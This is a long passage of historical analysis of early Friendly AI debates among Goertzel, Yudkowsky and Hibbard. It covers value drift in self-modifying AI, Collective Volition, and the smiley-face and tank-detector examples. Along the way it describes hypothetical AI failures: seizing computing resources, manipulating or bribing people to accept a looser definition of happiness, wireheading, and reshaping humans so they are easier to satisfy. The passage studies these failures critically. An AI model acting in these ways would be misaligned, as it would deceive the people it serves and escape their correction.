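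These measures concern the program's own joy, growth and choice. A system can reward itself for happy thoughts regardless of whether anyone else is happy, just as a company can give its employees plenty of freedom while treating its customers badly. Goertzel partly addressed this with a proposed "Universal Mind Simulator", an AI with units devoted to studying and simulating other minds. He thought this would orient the system toward respecting them. Simulating other minds would help a machine find out what people want, but it would also help the machine manipulate them.

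Somebody would also have to choose the principle and its weights. Goertzel acknowledged that joy, growth and choice suit modern American culture better than many other cultures, and that he, an American, was projecting his own culture onto the future. He suggested this might be sensible, since the United States and similar countries were doing most of the work leading toward Transcension. That may explain why such values would be built in, but it gives people elsewhere no reason to accept them.

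He hoped the decision would come from "the collective wisdom and feeling" of a broad group of people. He was unsure about the American-style democratic process that Hibbard favored, but he did not want one person or a tiny research team to decide either.

He also doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do now once a Transcension had begun. He saw three ways to proceed: lie to people about this, persuade them that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against the will of most of them. Only persuasion was acceptable by his own values, and he was optimistic about it because people had eventually embraced nearly every earlier technology. He left the question of how they would make the decision to another essay.

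## 2004: whether abstract values would outlast human ones in a machine that rewrites itself

Goertzel valued growth, choice and joy for their own sake, but he also thought they were more likely than kindness to humans to last in an AI that rewrites its own program many times as it improves itself. If he was right, an AI could stop being Friendly even if Yudkowsky built it exactly as he intended.

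### Drift and attractors

Goertzel had described the danger in March 2002. Suppose an AI modifies itself while trying to stay Friendly, but a small mistake leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will use that flawed judgment to plan its next modification, which may make the judgment worse. Goertzel thought some error of this kind was almost inevitable. By his account, Yudkowsky expected that an AI clever enough to redesign itself would make too few errors for its idea of Friendliness to drift.

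In an invented example, if each rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling the AI's idea of Friendliness, the idea has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite because the AI is getting more careful, the total risk stays below 2% however many rewrites follow. Goertzel worried that the risk might not fall this way, since an AI with a slightly wrong goal would not see the goal as an error to fix.

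Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI's goals survive when it repeatedly rewrites itself. In February 2004, Goertzel argued that this was a reason to prefer abstract values. He thought a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" was unlikely to last, and so was anything as messy as human moral feeling. He gave a more abstract principle a better chance, especially if it resembled patterns the universe tends to produce anyway. He believed that growth, choice and joy fit this description, so he considered them safer.

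He called such patterns attractors, a term from the mathematics of changing systems for a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, which is the attractor, and rolls back if it is knocked a little way up the side. The inside of the bowl is the attractor's "basin of attraction". A marble on a flat table stays wherever the last knock left it. Goertzel was betting that his three values would recover from small disturbances, like the marble in the bowl, and that Friendliness, like the marble on the table, would not.

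Goertzel listed as one possibility that mind and reality might settle into the same state whatever people do now, and he had no idea how likely that was. His advice is useful only if the attractor can hold a machine that starts near it but cannot capture one that starts somewhere else.

### What the evidence supported

Goertzel's belief in attractors came partly from his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by copying, varying and selecting them. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, an online collection of his messages, Goertzel (2001) told Yudkowsky that the starting point hardly mattered in these experiments, because the population always moved toward fit solutions with large basins of attraction. He feared that indifference to humans might have a larger basin than warmth toward them.

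Yudkowsky replied that evolution requires imperfect copying, and asked why a Friendly AI would let its values change in its offspring. Goertzel answered that an AI unsure whether a change to itself is safe might try the change on a copy first, so even a cautious AI has a reason to make imperfect copies. Yudkowsky suggested shaping the selection pressures so that the first AIs able to replicate on their own would want to keep their offspring Friendly. Goertzel strongly suspected that the first ones would, but doubted that this would still be true 99 generations later.

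The experiments support his point that starting values can disappear, but they do not show that abstract values last longer. A genetic algorithm keeps whatever scores well on the programmer's test, so even a very specific trait would spread if the test rewarded it.

Goertzel had better evidence from human history. In his May 2002 essay, he observed that nearly all cultures value human life but disagree about capital punishment and abortion. He also noted that Americans had become much less harsh about adultery by women over 150 years, while their biology had hardly changed. Broad values do seem to outlast the rules that people derive from them. But all these people have the same kind of brain, and Goertzel thought some basic values, such as protecting children, came from biology. A machine that redesigns its own mind may lose whatever has kept human values steady.

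A broad value also lasts partly because it is compatible with many kinds of conduct. People who burned heretics to save their souls could say that they valued human life. Goertzel expected the practical results of his own principle to be radically different after a Transcension, and he saw nothing wrong with that. But people who know only that a machine still values choice know little about whether it will let them live.

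The 2002 essay also gives a reason to doubt that the three values would last equally well. Goertzel had divided values into "Easy" ones, which a programmer could define mathematically and wire in, and "Hard" ones, which a machine would have to learn from experience. He classed the creation of new patterns as Easy and happiness as Hard, and gave the Hard values only "a prayer of survival". Growth, which he defined in terms of patterns, should therefore outlast joy. A machine left with only growth would have no reason to spare anyone. One that kept growth and joy but lost choice would be following the principle that Goertzel had called un-Friendly.

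A value could change its meaning while keeping its name. Goertzel had considered giving an AI the extra goal of never changing its concept of Friendliness, but he thought this would be very hard to ensure. Every concept gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, and a major rewrite changes many of those links. The concepts of "choice" and "joy" have the same problem. He wrote in 2004 that they would start out grounded in human feelings and later gain "other, related groundings", which would also change their meanings.

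Goertzel was open about how little he knew. In 2002 he called his remarks speculations and intuitions, and in 2004 he said it was "basically unknown" how an AI's goals would behave as it repeatedly modified itself.

### Why a machine might guard any goal

Yudkowsky's main answer dates from 2002, before Goertzel's essay. He argued in his exchange with Hibbard that an AI judges any change to itself by its present goals, so it would remove any part of itself that tended to change them. This gives abstract goals no advantage, because a machine whose only goal was to protect hedgehogs would have as much reason to guard that goal as a machine whose goal was growth.

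*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), published in a volume that Goertzel co-edited, later made a general version of the argument. Omohundro held that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from modification, whatever the goals were, though he allowed for some exceptions.

Yudkowsky also objected to calling the process drift. In May 2002 he told SL4 that anyone who sees a self-improving mind as "randomly drifting" overlooks the forces that make it more than that. He wanted a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself. This was a goal for a good design, and CFAI did not show how to reach it.

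The argument from motive works well against Goertzel's 2001 fear that AIs would find one another more interesting than humans and give Friendliness lower priority, because a Friendly AI that foresaw this would try to prevent it. The argument works less well against his 2002 fear, because an AI may want to keep a goal and lack the skill to do so. A man determined to pass on his grandmother's recipe exactly may still write down the wrong amount of salt, and his daughter will then copy the mistake.

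She could find the mistake by asking someone who had eaten the original dish. *Creating Friendly AI* proposed a similar remedy, in which the AI would treat what its programmers said as evidence about what Friendliness is. In March 2002, Goertzel similarly proposed keeping an advanced Novamente in constant contact with friendly humans, because people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same meanings for their words. He warned that this was no "demonstrable panacea". It might fail if the AI rewrote itself much faster than people could talk to it.

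Later writers still took seriously the possibility that a mind's values might not last. According to *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, strong forces act on every part of a highly capable mind as it changes, so nothing in it lasts unless it has to. On that view, a designer needs a reason why a particular value must survive, and the fact that the value is abstract is not such a reason.

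### The power-hungry machine

Some people rejected Friendly AI because they expected any sufficiently powerful AI to seize all the computing power it could find. Goertzel thought this "Megalomaniac AI" was mostly a projection of human traits onto machines. He granted that such an AI would be hard to stop once it started, but guessed that its basin of attraction was not particularly large. He thought somebody would probably have to program a lust for power into it.

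He added that a lust for power would then be quite likely to persist, because it is simple and abstract. So even if abstraction helps a value last, it helps bad values as much as good ones.

He also overlooked an argument of his own. In January 2001 he had told Yudkowsky that many AIs would probably be hungry for resources. AIs that all wanted to create as much knowledge as possible, but disagreed about how, would compete for computing power without any hostility. They would need only a goal that more power helps to achieve, not a lust for power. Omohundro reached the same conclusion about resources in his paper. If the basin includes every machine that wants power as a means, it is therefore much larger than Goertzel guessed in 2004. Growth, as he defined it, is one of the goals that would make a machine want power.

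### Humaneness and belief in God

Goertzel also objected to Friendly AI's goal. In August 2003 Yudkowsky had written to the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the important thing was to be humane rather than human. Human nature includes tribalism as well as empathy, and "humane" described what people wish they were.

When Yudkowsky read a draft of Goertzel's essay, he complained that it did not do his theory justice. After they discussed it, Goertzel was still not certain he understood the theory, so he criticized a stand-in he called "Humane AI". Humane AI accepts an ethical system to the extent that the average person would call it good after careful thought and discussion. Goertzel reported in a note that Yudkowsky did not consider humaneness an ethical principle.

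Goertzel doubted that humaneness was well defined, because different ways of adding up people's wishes might give different answers. He also thought the majority could be wrong. Most people believe in God and consider this a good and important part of human nature, so it counts as humane by the definition. Goertzel considered the belief ethically undesirable, despite some valuable spiritual intuitions at its core, and felt a duty to keep it out of any AI. He admitted that this might sound "bizarrely egomaniacal", but pointed out that most people had once accepted slavery.

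Goertzel argued that using what people would wish if they were wiser as the standard would require somebody to define "wiser", which takes an ethical standard beyond what people are or wish they were. He thought an AI that started from growth, choice and joy would do more to help humanity become wise than one that started from current human nature.

The example of God is a weak objection to the theory Yudkowsky had published. CFAI did not base the AI's final values on personal beliefs, so a machine built that way would not adopt a belief in God just because most people hold it. It would judge the claim on the evidence, like any other factual claim.

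The problem of defining "wiser" is harder to answer, but Goertzel faced it too. When he expanded Smigrodzki's principle of finding rules that people will accept, he added that the people must be gaining knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness, so he, like Yudkowsky, needed some idea of better judgment. Three months later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the aim of Friendliness, making wiser human wishes the center of the theory.

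### Harmony with the universe

Goertzel also suggested that, all else equal, an ethical principle is better if it fits the way the universe works. Jef Allbright, another SL4 participant, had pointed out that the universe itself grows. Goertzel extended this idea to choice and joy, since evolution had produced creatures with stronger wills and, if humans can feel deeper joy than trilobites, more joy too. Friendly AI seemed to him to go against nature because it tried to preserve humanity, whereas in nature the old gives way to the new.

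This list of what the universe does is very selective. The evolution that produced joy also produced pain, parasites and mass extinctions, and disorder increases in the universe as a whole. Goertzel picked the tendencies he already valued. Even a complete list would not show that anyone should value what is on it. Hibbard made much the same point when he told Schoon in 2003 that values can come only from other values.

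In October 2004 Bostrom told SL4 that he had finished *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay on how "upward" evolution could end badly. He described a possible future in which competition produces ever more intelligent and intricate structures, but no being whose welfare matters. Such a future would meet Goertzel's definition of growth but contain no joy.

Goertzel wrote that reasoning about ethics has to stop at premises that people choose without a rational argument, and he did not claim to have proved his values from physics. He thought that being an attractor explained why some principles seem more convincing than others, but did not make them logically correct. People can also use facts about the universe to rule out hopeless aims. This is sensible, but it only narrows the options. In the discussion that led up to the essay, Smigrodzki said his approach let him dismiss pleasant ideas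 that cannot come true, such as a chemical rocket that flies faster than light.

This part of the essay includes a deliberately outrageous passage on the "Tao of Speciecide". Goertzel based it on Nietzsche's idea that a mature person would choose a good time to die. He meant it to offset what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humanity, and said he was not overwhelmingly attracted to either extreme. He also required the species to consent, so it would be unfair to read the passage as a plan. Its weak point is that only individuals can consent, not a species. If nine billion people chose to end their lives and one man did not, their choice would give nobody permission to kill him.

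### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel summed up the practical options as "AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother", a slogan he called tongue-in-cheek. The Buddha is an AI that follows Voluntary Joyous Growth and improves itself without limit. Big Brother is the Singularity Steward, a guardian that would keep human life much as it is. Goertzel found the Buddha more appealing but also riskier.

He considered a Steward because he thought doing nothing was also dangerous. Molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and advanced genetic engineering might eventually let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He was highly skeptical that people would give up such technologies or that education could remove the wish to destroy. He found ordinary safeguards somewhat plausible, but only under a worldwide police state, and even then rebels might get around them.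 He had more hope of altering the human brain, or of putting either kind of AI in charge.

The Steward would avoid the problem of drift because it would not rewrite itself. Goertzel wanted it to depend on humans to survive and to become more intelligent only if an outside threat appeared, such as an alien invasion. He imagined a pleasant life under its protection, with small city-states of like-minded people, no poverty, and plenty of growth in mathematics, music and art. He also accepted that it might forcibly alter the brains of researchers determined to launch a Singularity.

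He thought this machine would be much easier to build, but his own account of concepts casts doubt on that. To recognize dangerous research, the Steward would have to keep learning about new science, and learning changes the links between concepts even if the program stays the same. After a century, its concept of a dangerous thought might be very different from the one its builders gave it.

The Buddha would need both teaching and a suitable design. Goertzel compared the teaching to bringing up a child, with good examples and scolding, except that the teachers would also study and modify the machine's "brain". They would have to teach a specific ethical system, since a young mind cannot learn from abstract principles alone. In 2002 he had advised against waiting until Novamente was mature and then connecting its pleasure signal to its concept of human happiness. Novamente spreads most concepts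 across many nodes and links, so the right ones would be hard to find, and connecting them to the signal might change the concept.

Goertzel meant to make the values last by building them into Novamente's ordinary workings. He planned to reward the system for forming suitable concepts and to steer its logical reasoning toward conclusions that were surprising or linked to its own happiness. He hoped that following any other principle would then seem profoundly unnatural to it. Spreading a value across many processes protects it against a single error, but gives less protection if the AI replaces all those processes with better ones. It also makes the value harder for programmers to inspect.

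### Experiments first, then a decision

Goertzel wanted to put off choosing between the two options. He proposed studying AI below human level as quickly and carefully as possible, then sharing the results with the public and educating people so that the decision could draw on many informed judgments. If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, for example because it seemed likely to become megalomaniacal, he thought people should build the Steward and proceed very slowly. If the danger seemed acceptable compared with the others, he thought they should build self-improving AI as fast as possible and teach it their values.

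The experiments could test his main claim. Researchers might give some copies of a simple self-modifying program an abstract goal and others a specific one, let them all rewrite themselves, and count how many kept their goals. They would also have to check whether those programs still behaved as intended, since a program could keep the name of a goal while changing what it meant. Goertzel expected the results to support him but acknowledged that they would have limited value, because a Transcension would make all earlier expectations obsolete. Waiting for evidence was still the most sensible part of his plan, because so little existed in 2004.

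He also had a tactical reason for caution. A Transcension that tried to let people go on living as they do now would meet less opposition and so be more likely to succeed. He still expected some opposition, and mentioned the lawsuits against Alcor, an organization that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

Goertzel doubted that either a democratic process or a tiny research team should choose the values, but he thought a small group could build an AI that changed the world whatever most people felt about it. He thought a Steward would most likely come from a power bloc pursuing its own interests, unless the world's politics became more rational and ethical or a fairly small group with good intentions built one first.

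Goertzel's preferred solution was a "Global Brain Mindplex", an AI that would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and send the results back for people to think about. He hoped it could serve as the Steward and help create the wise institutions that humans had failed to create alone. But people would have to build it before it could help anyone decide, and he thought this would take people with a lot of money, great skill at working together and "genuinely broad-minded positive ethical intentions".

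## 2004 to 2005: a learned definition of happiness against Collective Volition

Goertzel worried that a machine's concepts would change as the machine did. In October 2004 Hibbard proposed a machine whose concept of happiness would keep changing by design, with people guiding the changes. The proposal comes at the end of *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (Hibbard 2004), a three-page paper for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Most of the paper is about combining branches of AI such as vision and language.

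Five months earlier, Yudkowsky had written a new theory, Collective Volition. Hibbard attacked it in December 2005 but said it had come to resemble his own proposal.

### Two sets of learning processes

Hibbard described a brain as a group of learning processes that share information, each with its own reinforcement value. For example, one process might take in raw images and the body's movements, build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, and be rewarded for predicting the next image correctly. Its reward doesn't depend on food, but a process that looks for food can use the map.

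Hibbard divided the machine's values in the same way. In the 2001 design, engineers trained a happiness recognizer once and hard-wired the result. In the new design, one set of processes keeps learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes as human agree with it. Another set learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognizes. Hibbard compared this continual learning to the way people keep relearning how to read the faces of those they care about.

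The machine's outward behavior would serve only human happiness, while the processes that model the world would aim for accurate predictions. Hibbard thought this was enough to produce intelligence. For instance, a machine designed to make its teachers happy would have a reason to learn their language.

The new design can correct mistakes that the hard-wired version would have kept forever. Suppose a nerve injury has left a woman with a permanent smile. A fixed recognizer that relied on faces would always count her as happy. With the new design, she can tell the machine that it is wrong, and it can learn to give more weight to her words. People could also reject the first of Yudkowsky's mannequins they saw, and the machine could learn from that. Hibbard's own reason for the redesign was that the world would keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were altering it.

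Another advantage of the division, which he did not mention, is that the recognizer gains nothing by reporting more happiness than people think there is. Developers now use a similar division when they train a reward model on human judgments and then use its output to train another AI.

### Agreement can be manufactured too

The acting processes have an incentive to inflate the score, because the reward is easier to earn if people accept a looser definition of happiness. A machine could persuade people that a drugged stupor counts as happiness, bribe them to agree, or play recordings of people saying yes. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw "no relevant difference" between the old design and the new one.

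That seems too harsh for a weak machine, since people can still correct its mistakes before they matter. But people can do this only while they can see what the machine is doing and it can't control their answers.

Asking "the currently recognized set of humans" is also somewhat circular. The people whom the machine already counts as human decide who else is human, and anyone it leaves out has no say. If slaveholders had trained such a machine in 1800 and been its first judges, it might have been rewarded for leaving out the slaves. The rule could also extend recognition to people who had moved into machines. The outcome would depend on the first judges, and Hibbard did not say how to choose them.

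### Life satisfaction instead of pleasure

*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, July 2005) revised what the machine should recognize. Hibbard submitted a version of the paper to an AAAI symposium on machine ethics. His argument begins with Thomas Hobbes's idea of a social contract, under which competing people cooperate. Hibbard thought the contract had been moving toward equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. Superintelligent machines would end that rough equality, so he wanted them to value everyone's well-being.

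He considered having experts write a formula for well-being, but preferred to let people express it through their own happiness, because this gave the most weight to their freedom. By happiness he now meant long-term life satisfaction. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", that people find happiness through a purpose outside their own pleasure and not by chasing immediate pleasure.

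Hibbard also cited a 2001 review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who distinguish two approaches to well-being. The hedonic approach defines it as pleasure and the absence of pain. The eudaimonic approach, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing, defines it as living well and making full use of one's abilities. Hibbard wrote that psychologists on both sides were looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction. This overlooks their disagreement, because on a eudaimonic view a person can be thoroughly satisfied and still live badly.

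The machine would favor lasting satisfaction through its discount rate, which sets how much a future reward counts compared with one today. Suppose a drug adds 10 points to a man's happiness this year and takes away 2 points in each of the next ten. If each year counts half as much as the year before, the losses add up to about 2 points, leaving a net gain of about 8. If each year counts 95% as much as the year before, the losses add up to about 15 points, leaving a net loss of about 5.

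A low discount rate gives the machine no reason to avoid a change whose effects never wear off. In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 participant, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on, which would count as long-term satisfaction. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize it as such, because they look for someone who is active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys intelligent conversation, and that the machine would share their standard. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine would care only about making them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is a large part of how they express their emotions.

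Hibbard's reply gives some protection against the switched-on brain, but it may conflict with his reason for choosing happiness, which was to let each person define well-being for himself. If satisfaction is whatever most people recognize as satisfaction, a contented hermit may not count as satisfied.

### Adding up the happiness of many people

The 2001 column warned against maximizing average happiness because the average rises when unhappy people die. The 2004 paper's remedy is to keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score. It also suggests weighting unhappiness much more heavily than happiness, so that the machine concentrates on people who are suffering.

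Suppose three people score 9, 8 and -5 on a scale from -10 to 10. The table shows what happens to the average if the third person dies, first with the original scores and then with every negative score tripled. Hibbard gave no number, so the factor of three is made up for this example.

| Situation | Scores | Plain average | Average with negative scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alive | 9, 8, -5 | 4 | 0.7 |
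| Third person dead and no longer counted | 9, 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Third person dead and counted at -10 | 9, 8, -10 | 2.3 | -4.3 |

Killing the third person more than doubles the plain average if the dead are left out of the calculation. Counting the death as -10 turns that gain into a loss, and tripling negative scores makes the loss larger. The tripling also changes whom the machine helps, because raising the third person from -5 to -4 now adds a full point to the average, while raising the second from 8 to 9 adds a third of a point.

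The rule for the dead works in this case but has odd results elsewhere. A patient in agony at -9 who begs to die must stay alive, because death would score -10. Hibbard mentioned euthanasia as one of the questions that politics would have to settle. The rule also gives a far-sighted machine a reason to prevent births unless it expects to abolish death, because every baby who eventually dies would count at -10 forever after.

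In 2005 Hibbard added a principle from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked how people would share out wealth if they did not know their own position in society, and concluded that they would do as much as possible for the worst off. Hibbard likewise wanted machines to try to raise the happiness of the least happy. He thought this would also prevent a majority from oppressing a minority.

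Rawls's principle conflicts with the rule for the dead. Once one person has died, the lowest score stays at -10 whatever the machine does for anybody else, so a machine that looked only at the lowest score would have no reason to do anything. Hibbard described a milder form of this problem, in which inconsolable people might distort the principle until the machine served nobody else. He hoped that a superintelligence could console everyone, but it could not console the dead. A designer could avoid the conflict by applying the principle only to the living and penalizing deaths separately.

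By June 2006 Hibbard was again suggesting that scores be averaged, this time to avoid rewarding a machine for simply changing the number of people. An average doesn't quite achieve this. If the three people in the last row of the table have a child who scores 5, the plain average rises from 2.3 to 3, even though the three are no happier than before.

The 2005 paper also limits when the machine can add computing resources. A machine that values accurate predictions might try to improve its model of the world by taking resources that people need. Hibbard allowed it to expand only when it predicted that this would bring a net gain in human happiness.

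He left the details of all these values to voters and their representatives, which was consistent with his politics. But the details would not have been easy for a legislature to settle, because a small change in how the rules treat the dead determines whether the machine has a reason to kill unhappy people.

### Collective Volition

Yudkowsky announced his new theory in June 2004. According to the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would "assume the entire human species is okay with this".

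Yudkowsky explained the central idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Collective Volition extends this to everyone. A machine would model people's minds and work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

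The machine would act only where these predicted wishes largely agreed. It would need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something, and a strong preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge" to either approve the predicted outcome or shut the machine down.

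Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would find out what procedure people wanted and could then replace itself. He did not explain how to build it. Two days after writing the essay, he was unsure that the rules about agreement belonged at the start, and he warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

### Politics and the other builders

Hibbard thought Collective Volition still gave too little weight to politics. Yudkowsky still worried more about accidents than about motives, and wrote that well-meaning academics were far more likely than al-Qaeda to be the first to build an AI that destroyed everyone.

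Hibbard inferred that the Institute's only plan was to build AI before anyone else. He could not imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the US government to seize the work. He gave the example of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, faced prison if he continued.

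He also asked how a machine that found no collective volition and shut itself down would stop other people from building a different machine. This is his best point about politics, because a safe failure protects people from only one machine. Yudkowsky had written that the Institute needed to finish before somebody else threw together an AI that could improve itself, but he gave no plan for slowing the others down.

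Hibbard was at least looking for a way to interest voters. In the July paper he noted that the planners of US Social Security, the national pension system, make 75-year projections, and that they expected productivity growth to fall to 1.6% a year by 2013 and stay there until 2079. Hibbard thought machines would eventually do every job, and repeated Hans Moravec's suggestion of gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He suspected that politicians avoided the subject for fear of ridicule.

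### Would people's wishes converge?

Hibbard doubted that a collective volition existed. He argued that a prediction about humanity covers many possible futures, and that people might want different things in each. Since physicists had not settled the laws of physics, he found it hard to imagine any machine, however powerful, predicting a single answer.

Yudkowsky had planned for part of this. He used the word "spread" for uncertainty about what someone would want. Where the spread was large, he wanted the machine to leave options open and wait for people to decide. In one example, the machine is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation of people's wishes would show between 78% and 82% of them supporting a proposal. He thought this much agreement might be enough to begin with, for "emergency first aid" and for writing the next procedure. Also, not every wish depends on unfinished physics.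 Most people, for example, will presumably go on wanting not to be murdered.

Hibbard therefore asked for too much when he required one volition across every future. But neither he nor Yudkowsky knew how much agreement there would be. Yudkowsky still hoped, as he had in CFAI, that people's kinder wishes would add up, though he conceded that enough spread could make the idea unworkable.

### What teaches the machine, and what it predicts

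Hibbard repeated his 2003 objection that the Institute had not said what values would guide the machine while it matured. The Institute answered that it planned to build a "really powerful optimization process" that would not be a conscious mind and would need no such values. Hibbard replied that human brains and evolution both depend on reinforcement, and that intelligence without it might be too inefficient to be physically possible.

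Yudkowsky's essay does leave out the technical side, but Hibbard's own 2004 paper suggests a way to fill that gap. If processes whose only goal is accurate prediction can learn a model of the world, they can also learn a model of what people want, without having anyone's happiness as a goal. They would still need limits, as Hibbard recognized when he restricted the machine's use of computers.

Hibbard next objected that Yudkowsky's theory of Friendliness did not need to give prediction a special place. He argued that prediction is the essence of intelligence and that any intelligent machine will extrapolate its values into the future.

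This confuses two kinds of prediction. Suppose an old man believes his estranged brother is alive and well, but the brother has died abroad. A machine that predicts the old man's satisfaction may conclude that he will be happier if he never finds out. A machine that predicts his volition works out what he would choose if he knew everything, including that someone was keeping a secret from him, and he might well choose to be told. A superintelligence could make both predictions accurately, but its values determine which one it acts on, so a theory of Friendliness has to address the choice between them.

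Hibbard also found it inconsistent that Yudkowsky ridiculed machines that judge happiness by people's expressions, yet wrote that his own machine would change the rules if people screamed. Hibbard asked how it would recognize a scream if other machines could not recognize a smile. Yudkowsky planned for the machine to model people's minds, which doesn't require it to reward any particular sound. But it would still have to decide whose minds to model, and Yudkowsky had no firm answer for infants or people with brain damage.

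### A final state and a mathematical proof

Hibbard objected that the theory assumed a "final" state of human history, when history has always been open-ended. This is mostly a misreading. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect humankind to use Collective Volition forever, and that people would gradually move to direct voting as they became wiser. Hibbard could fairly have objected, though, to Yudkowsky's guess that the procedure's successor might include a bill of rights that bound every later system even if people changed their minds.

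Hibbard's last objection was to a proposal in Yudkowsky's *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005) to find a property that an AI could be mathematically proved to keep however often it rewrote itself. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. He also cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human.

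This objection is weak. The theorem shows that some truths have no proof in the system, but it doesn't show that this property is one of them. Programmers routinely prove useful things about particular programs. Penrose's argument requires people to know that the system is consistent, which they may not. Yudkowsky had also allowed for a proof that assumed the consistency of ordinary arithmetic. In a conversation in May 2004, he had limited such proofs to things the AI controls almost perfectly, such as its own transistors.

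Löb's theorem, a related result, does cause trouble. It implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI therefore can't approve its successor just because the successor will take only actions it proves safe. The Institute later worked on this problem, though according to a comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, it is "neither obvious nor certain" that the work brings a Friendly AI closer.

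Yudkowsky had already pointed out a more serious difficulty. Suppose the programmers prove that the AI maximizes its "reward channel", by which they mean a green button. The AI might redefine the channel as a counter inside itself, and the proof would still hold. A proof can therefore guarantee that a goal lasts without showing that the goal is desirable.

### Were the proposals converging?

Hibbard said that once prediction moved into the theory of intelligence, Collective Volition was similar to his own proposal. The two do have a good deal in common, since both count everyone, need detailed models of people, and try to keep the programmers' opinions from deciding the outcome. In May 2004 Yudkowsky complained that he had seen no other proposal that allowed for the programmers being wrong about morality. Hibbard's October paper partly answers this complaint by letting people correct the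 machine's idea of happiness, and to that extent he had moved closer to Yudkowsky.

He also thought his extra weight for unhappiness resembled Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes". The resemblance is superficial, because Yudkowsky's rule was about how far to trust an uncertain prediction, and people can say no without being unhappy.

One important difference Hibbard named was that his machine would keep interacting with people, whereas he understood the Institute to want a volition computed in advance and then fixed as the machine's value. Hibbard overstated the contrast, since Yudkowsky's procedure could revise itself. But in Hibbard's design living people answer for themselves, while Collective Volition predicts what they would say. Yudkowsky guessed that people would be hurt if the machine argued with them or showed them its reasoning.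 Hibbard's approach gives people a better chance to notice that the machine has misunderstood them.

It also gives the machine a reason to change the people who define its goal. In June 2004, four months before Hibbard presented his revision, Yudkowsky warned SL4 that an AI that tried to satisfy human desires might alter humans to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard's revised design has this fault, as he acknowledged in 2012. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid it by having the AI make the decision that humankind would make, instead of treating people's desires as something to satisfy. But the AI's decisions would help shape the future people whose wishes it was predicting, and he was still looking for a way to keep the prediction from being circular.

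## 2006 to 2008: the dispute over tiny smiling faces

Hibbard had criticized Collective Volition on his own website. Yudkowsky next criticized Hibbard in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Nick Bostrom was co-editing. It was one of two drafts he had posted by 5 June 2006, and he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. In it he quoted a long passage from Hibbard's 2001 column and asked what a machine built that way would do with a galaxy. Hibbard objected the same day, and over the next ten days the two exchanged five messages on SL4 and three other mailing lists.

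### From mannequins to smiley faces

In May 2003 Yudkowsky's example had been tiny mannequins. A year later, in his essay on Collective Volition, he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal it could meet by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also described an AI that values a reward button and fills the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward. This second AI is wireheading, while the first leaves its reward signal alone and pursues a goal that its training gave it by mistake.

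The essay did not mention Hibbard, but the 2006 draft did, and it included the question "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" As Hibbard noted in his *Reply to AIRisk*, the chapter used his column as an example of technical failure, in which a system does not do what its builders expect. The chapter did not argue that happiness is a bad thing to want.

The tiny smiling faces are easier to remember than the earlier mannequins but also easier to dismiss, because a good mannequin might pass for a person and a smiley would not. Hibbard based most of his defense on the point that a small child can tell a smiley from a face.

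### The army's tank detector

The chapter illustrated how such a mistake could happen with a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky told more fully two years later in a blog post, *Magical Categories*. Researchers want a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each, and test it on the rest. It gets every one right. The Pentagon then tries the network on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather.

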